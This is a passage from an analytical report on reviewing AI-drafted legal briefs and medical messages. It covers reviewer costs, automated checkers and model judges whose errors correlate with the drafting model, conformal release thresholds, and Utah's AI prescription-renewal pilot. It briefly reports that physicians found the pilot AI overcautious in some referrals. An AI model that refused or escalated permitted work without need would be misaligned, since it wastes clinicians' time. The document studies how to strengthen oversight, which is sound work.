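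Claims about speed often leave out review time. *Parthenon Law* estimates that a legal matter takes its AI system about ten minutes and a lawyer 12.6 hours, making the system roughly 70 times as fast. The ten minutes don't include the lawyer's review. If the review took 5 hours, the whole job would take about 5 hours 10 minutes, which is 2.4 times as fast as a lawyer working without the system.

Checking is also likely to get slower as models improve, because they cite more cases per document and less familiar ones. Liu and colleagues found that the cases GPT-3.5 models chose had been cited a median of over 500 times by courts and others, compared with as few as 105 times for GPT-4o models. A lawyer may know a landmark decision well enough to notice that a brief misdescribes it, but has to read an obscure one. An obscure case may also be hard to find. In the Princeton team's test set, 132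 genuine citations returned no result in CourtListener, a large free database, so a failed search there doesn't prove that a case is invented. The checker then has to try a commercial service, some of which charge up to $100 per query.

The time needed to check a brief is the number of citations multiplied by the time each one takes. If a brief goes from 15 citations at 5 minutes each to 25 at 10 minutes each, checking it takes more than 4 hours instead of 1 hour 15 minutes, even if the new model invents fewer cases. The longest brief that the Princeton team collected, which predates AI drafting, had over 1,000 citations. At 10 minutes each, checking them would take more than 166 hours.

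Software can shorten the work by showing the reviewer where to look. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) describes an experiment in which 206 law students worked with legal complaints. Those who saw highlighted passages finished 30% faster with no measurable loss of quality, while AI summaries alone saved no time. The paper also reports a randomised trial of a tool for reviewing default judgments, which are rulings against people who never responded to a lawsuit. The tool shows highlights and citations, and its users were faster and more accurate.

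A lawyer who skips the check may simply pass the cost to someone else. UIC Law Library's *Flood of AI-Related Sanctions Persist* describes an Alabama case in which the court ordered a lawyer to pay the other side more than $55,000 for the time it spent dealing with AI fabrications. At $349 an hour, that would be about 158 hours of work.

### How many reviewers a large service needs

Suppose a service produces 10,000 drafts a day and each review takes 90 seconds. The reviews take

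10,000 × 90 ÷ 3,600 = 250 hours

If each person works 7 hours a day, this requires 36 reviewers, with only 2 hours to spare between them. If three were ill, the other 33 could provide 231 hours, and 760 drafts would be left over at the end of the day. To have 36 reviewers on duty every day of the year, the service needs about 60 on staff if each works 220 days.

The number of reviewers needed depends heavily on the assumed time per draft. At 153 seconds, the median in Groningen for a reply based on a usable draft, the same service would need 61 reviewers on duty. At 270 seconds, the average for editing visit notes in simulations, it would need 108.

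An individual doctor has to review drafts on top of a full day's work. Primary care physicians at one academic medical centre received 8,000 to 15,000 inbox messages a year, according to *Recommendations for Clinicians, Technologists, and Healthcare Organizations*. If a model drafted a reply to every message, reviewing the drafts at 90 seconds each would take a doctor 200 to 375 hours a year.

### The cost of each error caught

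If a review costs c, the average cost of catching one erroneous draft is

c ÷ (p × d)

If each review costs $4, 2% of drafts contain errors, and reviewers catch half of those bad drafts, then each one caught costs $4 ÷ (0.02 × 0.50) = $400. A service with 10,000 drafts a day would spend $40,000 a day on review and catch 100 of its 200 bad drafts.

When the model improves, the organisation still pays for every review but catches fewer errors. The last column also subtracts the errors that reviewers introduce, at an assumed damage rate of 0.1%:

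| Draft error rate | Bad drafts caught per day | Cost per error caught | Cost per error after subtracting new ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 100 | $400 | $443 |
| 1% | 50 | $800 | $998 |
| 0.5% | 25 | $1,600 | $2,658 |
| 0.1% | 5 | $8,000 | Review adds about 5 errors a day |

A law firm might pay $1,600 to remove an invented citation, since fines and the other side's legal fees can cost far more. A clinic might not pay that much to correct a slightly wrong waiting time. The organisation therefore has to calculate the cost separately for each kind of error, using that error's p and d.

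Cheaper models don't lower these costs much, because most of the $4 pays for the reviewer's time. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that the cost of automating work is falling much faster than the cost of verifying it, which depends on scarce experts. The paper predicts that organisations will respond by releasing more unverified work. An organisation whose largest expense is review will also be tempted to make its reviewers work faster.

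### When reviewers have to hurry

Halving the review time to 45 seconds per draft would halve the cost to $2 per draft and the number of reviewers to 18. If the catch rate stayed at 50%, the service would save $20,000 a day without missing more errors. But the catch rate would probably fall. Liu and colleagues note that lawyers who filed false citations have cited lack of time as their reason for not checking carefully.

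When time is short, reviewers will probably have the most trouble catching errors that they can find only by looking something up. Suppose that reading a draft takes 45 seconds and searching the record takes 3 minutes. With an average of 90 seconds per draft, a reviewer has time to search the record for one draft in four. With 60 seconds, this falls to one in twelve. With only 45 seconds, the reviewer has no time to search, and can still correct a garbled sentence but will approve a wrong dose that looks plausible.

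The cost per error caught can fall even as more errors get through. If hurried review lowered the catch rate from 50% to 30%, each caught error would cost 2 ÷ (0.02 × 0.30) = $333 instead of $400, but 140 bad drafts a day would go out instead of 100. The slower review costs $20,000 a day more and catches 40 more errors, or $500 for each additional error caught. A manager should decide whether preventing one more error is worth $500, and ignore the lower average cost. If the catch rate fell below 25%, the hurried review would miss more errors and also cost more per error caught.

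None of the hospital timings above came with a count of missed errors, so they can't show how fast the catch rate falls. Before setting a quota, an organisation should measure this by giving randomly chosen groups of reviewers different daily quotas and planting the same errors in their drafts.

### Where full review is practical

Full review makes sense when a draft replaces a lot of writing and the reviewer already knows the facts. Visit notes are a good example, because the clinician was in the room. *Application of artificial intelligence tools and clinical documentation burden* combines 17 studies that included review and editing in documentation time, and finds that AI tools significantly reduced that time. Sixteen studies found a reduction, and the exception was about patients' messages. The reductions varied widely, and a statistical test suggested that small studies with disappointing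 results may be missing, so the average reduction is probably overstated.

Reviewing every brief in full is practical because a firm files few of them, each one matters, and the lawyer has to check the authorities whether or not a draft saves time. The firm can reduce the work by asking the model to cite fewer, better-known cases, as long as they support the argument equally well.

Fully reviewing AI-drafted replies to patients' messages often takes as much time as the drafts save. The review is still necessary, so this is a reason to turn the drafts off where staff rarely use them. In Groningen, neurologists started from the draft in 95% of their replies and gastroenterologists in 30%, with the same prompts. A hospital could keep the drafts for neurology and either rewrite the prompts for gastroenterology or let the gastroenterologists write their own replies.

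Having a person review every reply makes a live conversation much slower. If a chatbot gives 20 replies and each waits 90 seconds for approval, the patient waits an extra 30 minutes, even with a reviewer free at every turn. Guardrailed AMIE avoids these delays by holding only the final advice for review, though overseeing it still took about 60% of the physician time of a full consultation. Someone who asks at night what to do about chest pain can't wait even for that one review, so a service that accepts such questions needs an emergency text that physicians have approved in advance.

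## Use automated checks to direct the reviewer

A reviewer with 90 seconds per draft has no time to search the patient's record, and a lawyer may need five hours to read every decision cited in a brief. An *automated checker*, software that looks for errors in a draft, can do part of this work and point the reviewer to the passages most likely to be wrong. In a recent test of legal citations, the checker that found the most errors caught 84% of them, but about six in ten of its warnings were false. Language models also tend to make the same mistakes, so a checker built on one may miss errors that another model made in the draft.

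### Look up each fact and citation

The simplest checks follow fixed rules, need no language model and give the same result every time. Software can compare the name, date of birth and allergies in a draft with the patient's record. It can also flag any telephone consultation note that describes a physical examination. *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) found this mistake in two of three commercial products.

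Checking a citation takes more steps. Liu and colleagues at Princeton used an agent, a language model that chooses its own next action and can use tools such as a search engine. The agent works through an excerpt from a brief roughly as follows:

1. List every citation, quotation and statement of what a court held, and mark each as pending.
2. Look up each citation in the free database CourtListener and compare the case name there with the one in the brief.
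3. Open the decision and search for the quoted words.
4. Read the text around them to see whether the court held what the brief claims.
5. If the database has no entry, search the web.
6. Mark each item as correct or wrong, and stop when all are settled or after 30 steps.

In one run, CourtListener had no entry for *Walters v. Benedict College*, a real 2006 decision. The agent found another federal court document that cited the decision under the same number, and correctly let the citation pass.

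The Princeton test has 1,300 excerpts. A thousand come from federal appeal briefs filed between 2012 and 2021, before lawyers drafted with language models, and the researchers planted errors in half of these. The other 300 are statements by language models of what a case held. The team kept 390 excerpts for the final test. The table shows the share of each kind of error that two of the agents found:

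| Kind of error | GPT-5 agent | Claude Code with Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Case that does not exist | 100% | 93.5% |
| Case name and citation that belong to different cases | 100% | 83.8% |
| Wrong page reference | 52.8% | 3.6% |
| Quotation with a word or two changed | 95.2% | 71.7% |
| Decision that does not support the point | 83.2% | 66.4% |
| All errors | 84.4% | 62.8% |

Without the tools, GPT-5 found only 58.2% of the errors. Page references were hard to check partly because a fifth of the decisions the agents opened had no page numbers or no usable text. A firm that connects its checker to a commercial database should do better on page references. CourtListener also doesn't record whether a later court has reversed a decision, so an agent that relies on it can approve a precedent that is no longer law.

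The GPT-5 agent averaged 15.3 steps per excerpt, and the typical excerpt had two citations. At that rate, a brief with 30 citations would need about 230 steps. The agent ran out of steps on 29.5% of the excerpts, and this explained more than a third of the missed errors the researchers analysed. Newer models may be faster and more accurate, but a firm would have to test them on whole briefs, which are harder to keep track of than excerpts.

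### What an F1 score implies about false alarms

The GPT-5 agent had an F1 score of 55.0%. F1 combines a checker's *recall*, the share of the errors it finds, with its *precision*, the share of its flags that are right. It uses the same formula as edit-F1, the measure of editing load.

The agent's precision was 40.8%, so its F1 score is 2 × 0.408 × 0.844 ÷ (0.408 + 0.844) = 0.55. Readers can't tell from this score alone how many false alarms there were. A checker with 55% recall and 55% precision would also score 0.55. For every 100 errors, that checker would find 55 and raise 45 false alarms, while the GPT-5 agent found 84 and raised about 122.

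False alarms would be a greater burden in practice. About a quarter of the citations in the Princeton test contained an error. If a firm's briefs had a tenth as many errors, the agent would find about 8 instead of 84, but it would still raise at least 122 false alarms, or more than 14 for each real error.

Claude Code had a higher F1 score of 68.8%, because its precision was 76.1%. For every 100 errors, it found 63 and raised about 20 false alarms. F1 gives precision and recall equal weight, but a lawyer who faces a fine for one invented case may care more about recall. Per 100 errors, the GPT-5 agent would find about 22 more than Claude Code but raise about 103 more false alarms. That is nearly five more false alarms for each extra error found, which would take a lawyer 48 minutes to dismiss at 10 minutes each. Roughly a third of the extra errors found would be wrong page references, which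 rarely mislead a judge. A firm might therefore run both checkers and review everything Claude Code flags, but only the GPT-5 agent's flags on quotations and holdings.

### Compare each sentence with the record

Medical drafts need a check against the patient's record. *VeriFact* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2025) presents a checker for summaries of hospital stays. It splits the summary into short statements and the clinical notes into short facts. For each statement, it retrieves the most relevant facts, and a language model labels the statement as supported, not supported or not addressed, and gives a reason. In one AI-written summary, a patient was intubated "due to worsening septic shock", but according to the nursing notes, staff had intubated him for a procedure. The checker marked the statement as not supported.

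Three clinicians labelled each of 13,290 statements about 100 patients, and the researchers settled disagreements by majority vote and further review. The checker matched the final labels up to 92.7% of the time, while clinicians agreed with one another at most 88.5% of the time. High overall agreement does not show that a checker catches errors, because if 90% of statements are supported, a checker that approved everything would match the labels 90% of the time. When at least one clinician considered a statement unsupported, the clinicians agreed only about a third of the time, so the final labels are uncertain for the statements that matter most.

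The labelling took 1,618 hours, or about 2.4 minutes per statement for each clinician. At that rate, one person would need more than an hour to check a summary with 30 statements, which is too long for a hospital to spend on every patient.

A checker can also be too literal. In a test on 100 consultations reported in *Beyond Literal Summarization* (2026), a model flagged an average of 35.2% of the content of AI-written notes as hallucinated, while human annotators flagged 10.4%. The model had flagged "postprandial pain" where the patient said "pain after I eat", and a drug's generic name where the transcript had the brand name. Instructions to accept synonyms and reasonable clinical inferences brought its rate within 1.3 percentage points of the annotators'.

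The opposite mistake is to accept a statement because some sentence in the source supports it. Fox and colleagues found that two products recorded a treatment as delivered care even though the clinician had explicitly retracted it during the consultation. A checker that looked only for a matching sentence would find the clinician's first remark and approve the note. Comparing the draft's sentences with the source also can't reveal what the draft leaves out, and model judges told to look for missing facts have done little better than guessing.

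### Ask again and measure disagreement

Some errors have no source to check against. If a model is guessing, it may give a different answer each time, and *semantic entropy* measures how much the answers differ in meaning. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, calculate it in three steps. They ask the model the same question ten times, group the answers that mean the same thing, and compute

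entropy = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of answers in group i. Two answers belong to the same group if each implies the other, so "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" count as one.

Suppose a clinic asks a model ten times how long to wait before sending in a stool sample. If all ten answers say three weeks, the entropy of the answers is 0. If eight say three weeks and two say four, it is 0.50, and if all ten differ, it is 2.30. The clinic can send drafts with high entropy to a physician.

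For a longer draft, software first splits the text into claims and writes questions that each claim would answer. It then asks the model each question three times. A note with 20 claims and two questions per claim would need 120 extra answers.

Across 30 combinations of models and question sets, a randomly chosen wrong answer had a higher entropy than a randomly chosen right one 79% of the time. Chance would give 50%, and a measure based only on wording gave 69%. The models tested are now old. More fundamentally, a model that gives the same wrong answer every time has an entropy of zero, and Farquhar and colleagues state that the method does not help in such cases. If the Groningen model had answered "three weeks" every time, this check would not have flagged the advice that the physician changed.

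### Have a second model read the draft

A second language model can read the whole draft and look for any kind of error. *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (Chen, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) describes such a checker, built for Stanford Health Care. For each new message, the software finds up to five similar past messages, matched by physician, department and specialty, along with the clinicians' replies. A model reads these together with the new message, the draft and information from the patient's record. If it finds an error, it assigns one or more of 59 error codes, such as missed escalation (failing to send the patient to more urgent care).

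One physician independently labelled 100 messages. When the checker had access to past replies, its codes matched the physician's exactly for 50 messages, and its F1 score for individual codes was 0.500. Without past replies, the figures were 33 and 0.256. But the physician found errors in 57 drafts and the checker flagged only 36, so it missed at least 21 drafts with errors. It flagged wording more often than the physician did and clinical reasoning less often. It also performed poorly on the hospital's own working rules, some of which were unwritten.

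The researchers chose about half of the 100 messages because an automated check had flagged them, so 57% is not Stanford's draft error rate. A checker that learns from past replies can also miss errors that are common in those replies. If a department's physicians routinely forget to ask about pregnancy, the checker won't flag a draft for omitting that question.

The instructions to a second model can matter more than the choice of model. Fox and colleagues had the same model judge 1,295 possible errors in clinical notes twice, with the same evidence but different instructions. It confirmed 9.3% when told to reject any error it could defensibly reject, and 79.0% when given a lenient instruction. The strict instruction produced few false alarms, and a physician among the authors upheld 20 of 21 errors that the model had confirmed under it. But the physician also reviewed nine important errors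 that the model had rejected under that instruction and judged all nine genuine, so a strict checker's approval is weak evidence that a note is sound.

A second model from another company may not catch what the first one missed, because models often make the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on a multiple-choice test. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected if they had chosen randomly among the wrong answers. The overlap was larger between models from the same company and between more accurate models, even those from different companies.

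Models that judge other models' work also tend to make the same errors as each other. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) looked at the errors that one fast, cheap judge made most confidently. Other judges gave the same wrong verdict 96% of the time, compared with an expected 50% if their errors had been independent. Passing the cheap judge's uncertain cases to a second model raised accuracy by at most 2.7 percentage points over the best single judge. Using two models this way mainly saves money, since the other judges cost 16 to 325 times as much as the cheap one.

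A checker is more likely to be independent of the drafting model if it has information the model lacked, such as the text of a decision or the full prescription history. A hospital or firm should therefore pay for access to good sources before it pays for a second or third model.

### Decide which drafts a person reads

Most checkers can score each draft for how likely it is to be wrong. Software then sends every draft that scores above a threshold to a person and releases the rest. This is an option only where the law allows release without review, so it could suit a clinic's messages but not court filings.

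Suppose 30 of 1,000 drafts contain errors. The checker flags 80% of the bad drafts, which is 24, and 10% of the 970 sound ones, which is 97. Reviewers therefore read 121 drafts instead of 1,000. With more time for each draft, they catch 70% of the errors in front of them, compared with 40% when they had to read everything:

- Full review misses 30 × 0.60 = 18 errors.
- Review of the flagged drafts misses 24 × 0.30 = 7.2 errors, and the checker misses another 6, so about 13 errors go out.

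At 90 seconds per draft, full review takes 25 hours. The 121 flagged drafts take about 10 hours at five minutes each.

The advantage depends on the checker's sensitivity, which is 80% here. Selective review catches more errors than full review if

sensitivity × catch rate on flagged drafts > catch rate in full review

Here 0.80 × 0.70 = 0.56, which is more than 0.40. The break-even sensitivity is 0.40 ÷ 0.70, or 57%.

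Now suppose the checker tends to make the same mistakes as the drafting model. It found 80% of the errors the clinic planted in a test, but it finds only 40% of those the model makes on its own. It flags 12 of the 30 bad drafts, and reviewers correct about 8 of those. About 22 errors go out, more than the 18 under full review. The reviewers notice nothing unusual because they read 109 drafts instead of 121 and still find errors in some of them.

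These figures leave out the errors that reviewers introduce. Reviewers see all 970 sound drafts under full review but only 97 under selective review. If they damage more than about 0.4% of the sound drafts they see in both cases, selective review releases fewer flawed drafts, even with the poor checker. That advantage may shrink, because a warning on a sound draft gives the reviewer a reason to change something.

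A clinic can detect a poor checker by measuring its sensitivity on errors the drafting model actually made, such as those experts marked in the question bank. The clinic can also have experts review a random sample of unflagged drafts for errors. In the example, 300 unflagged drafts would contain about two errors if the checker works as expected and about six if it doesn't.

The threshold determines how many drafts people read. With the same 1,000 drafts and a catch rate of 70% on flagged drafts, a checker might perform like this:

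| Threshold | Bad drafts flagged | Sound drafts flagged | Drafts to read | Errors released |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 50% | 3% | 44 | 20 |
| Middle | 80% | 10% | 121 | 13 |
| Low | 95% | 35% | 368 | 10 |

Moving from the middle to the low threshold means reading 247 more drafts to catch about three more errors. If the extra reading made reviewers hurry and their catch rate fell from 70% to 59%, that gain would disappear.

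The drafting model's own confidence is a poor basis for the score. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, tested six models on tasks such as answering questions and extracting names from text. Their average confidence ranged from 74% to 97%, while their error rates ranged from 3% to 80%. They were most overconfident on the tasks where their error rates were highest.

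### What conformal methods guarantee

*Conformal methods* use past cases that experts have marked to set the threshold so that it guarantees an average error rate, whichever model wrote the drafts. *Conformal Alignment* (Gui, Jin and Ren, 2024) applies one to AI-written chest X-ray reports. The software first learns from some of the marked reports to predict which ones are good. It then uses the rest, the calibration set, to decide which new reports to release and which to leave to experts.

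Suppose a clinic has 500 drafts in its calibration set, of which 15 are bad, and wants at most 1% of the drafts it releases without review to be bad. For each new draft, the software counts how many of the 15 bad drafts had a quality score at least as high, then computes

(1 + that number) ÷ (500 + 1)

A small result means that few bad drafts scored as high as this one. The software releases the draft if the result is no more than the target multiplied by the share of new drafts it releases. If it releases 90%, the limit is 0.9%, which a draft meets only if at most three of the 15 bad drafts scored as high. If the scores don't separate good drafts from bad ones well enough to meet the limit, the software releases fewer drafts, or none.

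Gui and colleagues found that a few hundred marked cases were enough in their experiments, but stricter targets need more. With 500 cases, the smallest possible result is 1 ÷ 501, or about 0.2%, so the software could never release a draft if the target were 0.1%.

The guarantee is that, on average over many batches, the share of bad drafts among those released will be no higher than the target. It doesn't cover any particular draft or month, or the errors that people miss in the drafts held back. *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* (2026), which offers similar guarantees for model judges, warns that they are not "absolute correctness certificates".

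The guarantee also depends on what counts as a good report. In the X-ray experiment, a report passed if software found that it matched the radiologist's report on at least 12 of 14 findings, so a report that missed a collapsed lung could still pass. A clinic would have to use its own definition of a consequential error and have experts apply it.

The main assumption is *exchangeability*, which means that the new drafts come from the same mix as the marked ones. A new prompt, a new model or a winter flu wave can break this assumption. Kotte applied thresholds set on one dataset to another on which the model's error rate exceeded the target, and the released outputs missed the target in 14 of 16 cases. The clinic therefore has to mark new drafts and recalibrate after each change. Tuning a threshold on past data does not in itself provide a conformal guarantee. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient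 for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) tunes its thresholds on held-out questions but claims no such guarantee, including when the data change.

Kotte also gives the smallest share of drafts that any such method must hold back:

(p − target) ÷ (1 − target)

If 3% of drafts are bad and the target is 1%, a perfect checker would have to hold back about 2% of all drafts. In 1,000 drafts, it would stop about 20 of the 30 bad ones, leaving 10 among the 980 released. If 31.3% of notes contain an error, as Fox and colleagues found, and the target is 5%, a person has to review at least 28% of notes. Real checkers have to hold back more because they also stop sound drafts.

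Another conformal method deletes doubtful claims instead of holding back the whole draft. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, found that strict targets often left answers empty or useless, and that distracting material in the input broke the guarantee. Deletion is also dangerous in a medical draft. If the software removes an uncertain sentence about when to seek emergency care, the patient may come to harm even if every remaining sentence is true. The paper also found that small models trained to judge whether a text supports a claim scored claims at least as well as large language models did, with less than a hundredth of the computation. This is encouraging for clinics with small budgets.

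### Design the review screen

The reviewer should see the evidence for a warning next to the passage it concerns. VeriFact shows each statement with its label, the reason for it, and the relevant notes, including their times and the kind of staff who wrote them. A physician who sees the nurse's entry about the procedure can correct the sentence about septic shock in seconds, but with only a red underline, the physician would have to search the record.

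Links to sources help less if reviewers treat the link itself as proof. Physicians have been more likely to accept a wrong answer when a source seemed to support it. The screen should therefore show the source passage, with enough surrounding text to reveal a later retraction or a qualification by the court.

The labels should distinguish statements that the evidence contradicts from statements for which the checker found no evidence. In the Princeton test, some genuine citations could not be found in CourtListener. An agent based on Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 65.9% of these as errors, while the GPT-5 agent flagged 25% and left another 25% undecided. A lawyer who sees the label "invented" may delete a sound authority, whereas "not found in this database" will lead them to try another database.

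Omissions can't be highlighted in the draft, so they need a separate list. For a reply to a patient's message, the list could contain each symptom or question that the draft doesn't address. For a brief, it could contain later decisions that cite or reverse the authorities the brief relies on.

Flags also affect how carefully people read the unflagged drafts. In the example of 1,000 drafts, suppose reviewers read all of them but take more care with the 121 flagged ones. If they still catch 40% of the errors in unflagged drafts, about 11 errors remain at release. If they stop reading unflagged drafts, 13 remain. With the poor checker, the same change raises the number from 14 to 22. Trusting the flags too much therefore does more harm when the checker is weak, and reviewers have no easy way to tell that it is.

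Stanford's drafts hint at which errors people overlook. When Chen and colleagues ran their checker on 1,570 drafts, it found 0.27 errors per draft in those clinicians had used and 0.69 in those they had discarded. However, missed escalations were 1.1 percentage points more common in the used drafts. Clinicians had used only 132 drafts, so this difference may be due to chance, but it fits the pattern of people rejecting obviously bad drafts while overlooking omissions in fluent ones.

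Neither the Princeton nor the Stanford team showed its checker's flags to working reviewers, so their results don't measure how much less carefully people read unflagged text. An organisation can measure this by planting errors that the checker misses and comparing the catch rate of reviewers who see the flags with that of reviewers who don't. If the flags lower the catch rate, the organisation can hide them until the reviewer has read the draft once. This takes longer, so it makes most sense for high-risk drafts.

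In a law firm, automated flags should affect only the order in which the signing lawyer checks citations. The lawyer has to check all of them anyway, and can start with the flagged ones while there is still time to replace an authority. The screen should not show a citation as cleared until a person has opened the decision.

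## Decide whether to review every output, a sample or none

Once an organisation knows how often the model errs and how well its reviewers and checkers perform, it has to decide how many outputs a person should read. A person must read every court filing, but the organisation can choose how much to review for many medical messages and routine legal letters. The best-documented attempt to reduce review in stages is a pilot for prescription renewals in Utah. Its first stage originally covered 250 patients, and even 250 cases without an error would be compatible with an error rate of about 1.2%.

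### Compare the harm prevented with the cost

Pre-release review removes errors from a share pd of all outputs and adds errors to a share (1 − p)b. If H is the average harm done by a consequential error, expressed in money, review is worthwhile when

H × [pd − (1 − p)b] > cost of the review + cost of the delay

Suppose a review costs $4, the wait costs the patient the equivalent of $1, and reviewers catch half of the errors and spoil 0.1% of sound drafts. Solving for p gives the draft error rate above which review is worth its cost. The rule of three then gives the number of test drafts, all without errors, that would show p to be below that rate:

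| Average harm of an error | Review is worthwhile if p is above | Error-free test drafts needed to show p is lower |
|---|---|---|
| $500 | 2.2% | 137 |
| $5,000 | 0.40% | about 750 |
| $50,000 | 0.22% | about 1,370 |

A clinic could therefore stop reviewing replies about appointment times after a fairly small test, but would need a much larger one for replies about doses. The threshold in this example can't fall below 0.2%, however large the harm, because at that point reviewers add as many errors as they remove.

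The money values are rough and people will disagree about them, but the calculation still shows which assumptions matter. An organisation should repeat it for each kind of output, because H varies far more than the cost of a review.

The main purpose of reviewing a sample after release is to detect a rise in the error rate, so an organisation should judge this kind of review by how quickly it would do that. It prevents little harm directly, because most errors are outside the sample and the rest are found only after release.

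### Utah's plan for reducing review

In January 2026, the US company Doctronic began using an AI chatbot to process prescription renewals for people in Utah. The state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can temporarily suspend state rules so that companies can test products those rules would block.

A patient first proves their identity and photographs the old prescription label or the bottle. The software checks the prescription against pharmacy records from the Surescripts network. The patient then answers questions about how well the drug is working, side effects, other medicines, allergies and recent changes in health. The software either recommends a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days or passes the case to a physician. It can't start a new drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance.

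The plan for review is in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025 despite its title. The state later approved pilots in which AI diagnoses and treats a few conditions, such as Nolla Health's pilot for mild acne. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* sets out stricter stages for those:

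| Stage | Doctronic's renewals, as first agreed | Newer pilots that diagnose and treat |
|---|---|---|
| Review before release | A physician reviews every renewal for the first 250 patients | Two physicians review and approve every prescription |
| Review after release | Physicians review every renewal for the next 1,000 patients | Physicians review prescriptions weekly, once they have agreed with the AI at least 95% of the time and it has missed no mandatory stop in hundreds of cases |
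| Sampling | Physicians review 5–10% of renewals each month | Physicians review at least 10% each month, plus every reported adverse event or disagreement |

Accounts of the first stage differ because the rule changed. The agreement defines the stage by number of patients. According to the FAQ, the pilot was originally to advance after 250 prescriptions in total, but each group of medications now advances separately, once it reaches 250 prescriptions and the office approves. The agreement also lists what Doctronic must measure at each stage, such as how often physicians agree with the AI, but doesn't set a passing score.

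On 20 April, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026), which had learned of the agreement only after the launch, called for the pilot's immediate suspension. It argued that every refill requires a clinical decision about dose, side effects and interactions, and that patients who keep renewing without one may stay on an outdated treatment for months or years.

The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) said that a physician was reviewing every renewal before it reached a pharmacy, that medical professionals had vetted the plan, and that the state could cancel the pilot at any time. That answer is reasonable for the first stage but not for the later ones, in which a renewal reaches the pharmacy before a physician sees it. In June the American College of Physicians objected to any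 system that approves renewals without a physician reviewing them at the time.

### What the first results show

In May the state published results for the first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and passed the other 28% to a physician. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that physicians agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals, while Marginal Revolution's *Doc in a Box* (2026) gives 97%. Both figures are correct, as Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* explains. The first physician agreed with 91% of the renewals and wanted more information on the rest. A second physician reviewed those, and at least one of the two agreed with 97% of the renewals overall.

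Doctronic would fail the 95% standard for the newer pilots with the 91% figure and pass with the other figure. The 91% is safer to use, because getting a second opinion only on the disagreements can only raise the rate. For a balanced comparison, the second physician would also need to check some of the renewals that the first had approved.

Neither figure is an error rate, because a physician can request a lab result for a correct renewal or approve a wrong one. A physician who approved everything without reading it would agree with the AI 100% of the time. In the experiments that gave physicians wrong AI answers, they caught only about a third of them, so a state that relaxes review when agreement is high may be doing so because reviewers were inattentive. Planting known errors among the renewals during the first stage would show how often physicians catch them, and therefore how far the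 agreement rate can be trusted.

The reviewers also judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered. If a patient forgot to mention a recent hospital stay, the AI and the physician could agree and both be wrong. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a slide presentation for the medical board, reports that physicians agree with the AI as often as they agree with each other, but this finding has the same weakness.

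The results come from Doctronic's own physicians, and the state has since begun an independent evaluation. About three months after launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents. Doctronic had rated the risk from disagreements between its AI and its physicians as minor to moderate at most. The office did not yet have strong evidence that the pilot benefited patients.

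### What 250 cases can prove

Even if physicians had found no errors in 250 unrelated cases, the error rate could still be as high as 3 ÷ 250 = 1.2%. At that rate, 12 of the next 1,000 patients would receive a wrong renewal before any physician looked at it.

Even this limit assumes the physicians catch every error. If they catch half, the limit doubles to 2.4%, and if they catch a third, it triples to 3.6%.

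Counting prescriptions instead of patients weakens the evidence further. Doctronic's co-founder Matt Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare that many people come back almost immediately for a second or third prescription. If 250 prescriptions came from 125 patients with two each, and the correlation between a patient's two results were 0.5, they would give as much information as 167 unrelated cases. The limit would then be 1.8% even with perfect reviewers.

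Sorting medications into separate groups is an improvement. Doctronic's list of about 190 drugs includes both folic acid, a vitamin, and apixaban, which prevents blood clots and can cause serious bleeding. If 2% of the first 250 patients took a drug like apixaban, the reviewers would have seen five such cases. Five cases without an error are compatible with an error rate of up to 45%. Under the new rule, reviewers must check 250 prescriptions in the group that includes such drugs before that group advances.

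### Four assumptions behind dropping review

The argument for replacing review with a good test result is that if the model rarely errs, most reviews find nothing, and the money would do more good elsewhere. Reviewers also make mistakes. The argument depends on four assumptions: the test cases resemble real use, the system doesn't change, rare errors aren't catastrophic, and the harm can be undone. The Utah pilot shows how each assumption can fail.

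Doctronic's proposal to the state cited a test on 500 urgent-care visits, in which the AI's treatment plan matched the clinician's 99.2% of the time. But urgent care deals mostly with new complaints, whereas the right decision on a renewal often depends on what has happened since the last prescription. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) lists facts that a full patient record may contain but pharmacy records don't reliably show, including kidney tests, blood pressure trends, a new pregnancy, and a hospital's decision to stop the drug. Reviewing real renewals is a much better test than the urgent-care study. But according to the memorandum, nobody knows how the people who choose to use the service differ from other patients, so early results may not hold once more people join.

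The office considered requiring access to the full record, but instead recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to share it or accept a free video appointment, and record the reasons if they decline. It argued that pharmacists, telehealth companies and busy clinics often renew prescriptions without a full record, and that about 22% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider who would hold one. This is a fair reason not to demand more of the AI than of other services, but it doesn't show that the error rate is low. According to the memorandum itself, missing information matters most in long-term illness, which the pilot covers.

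The system is also likely to change. Physicians judged that the AI was overcautious in 31% of the cases it passed to them, and Doctronic's other co-founder, Adam Oskowitz, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more. Of 1,000 requests, the AI recommends 720 renewals and passes 280 to physicians, 87 of them overcautiously and 193 with good reason. Suppose a tuned version approved all 87, but also 10 of the 193 it should have passed on. The 10 new mistakes alone would make up 1.2% of its 817 recommended renewals, which is about the lowest error rate that 250 reviewed cases with no errors can rule out.

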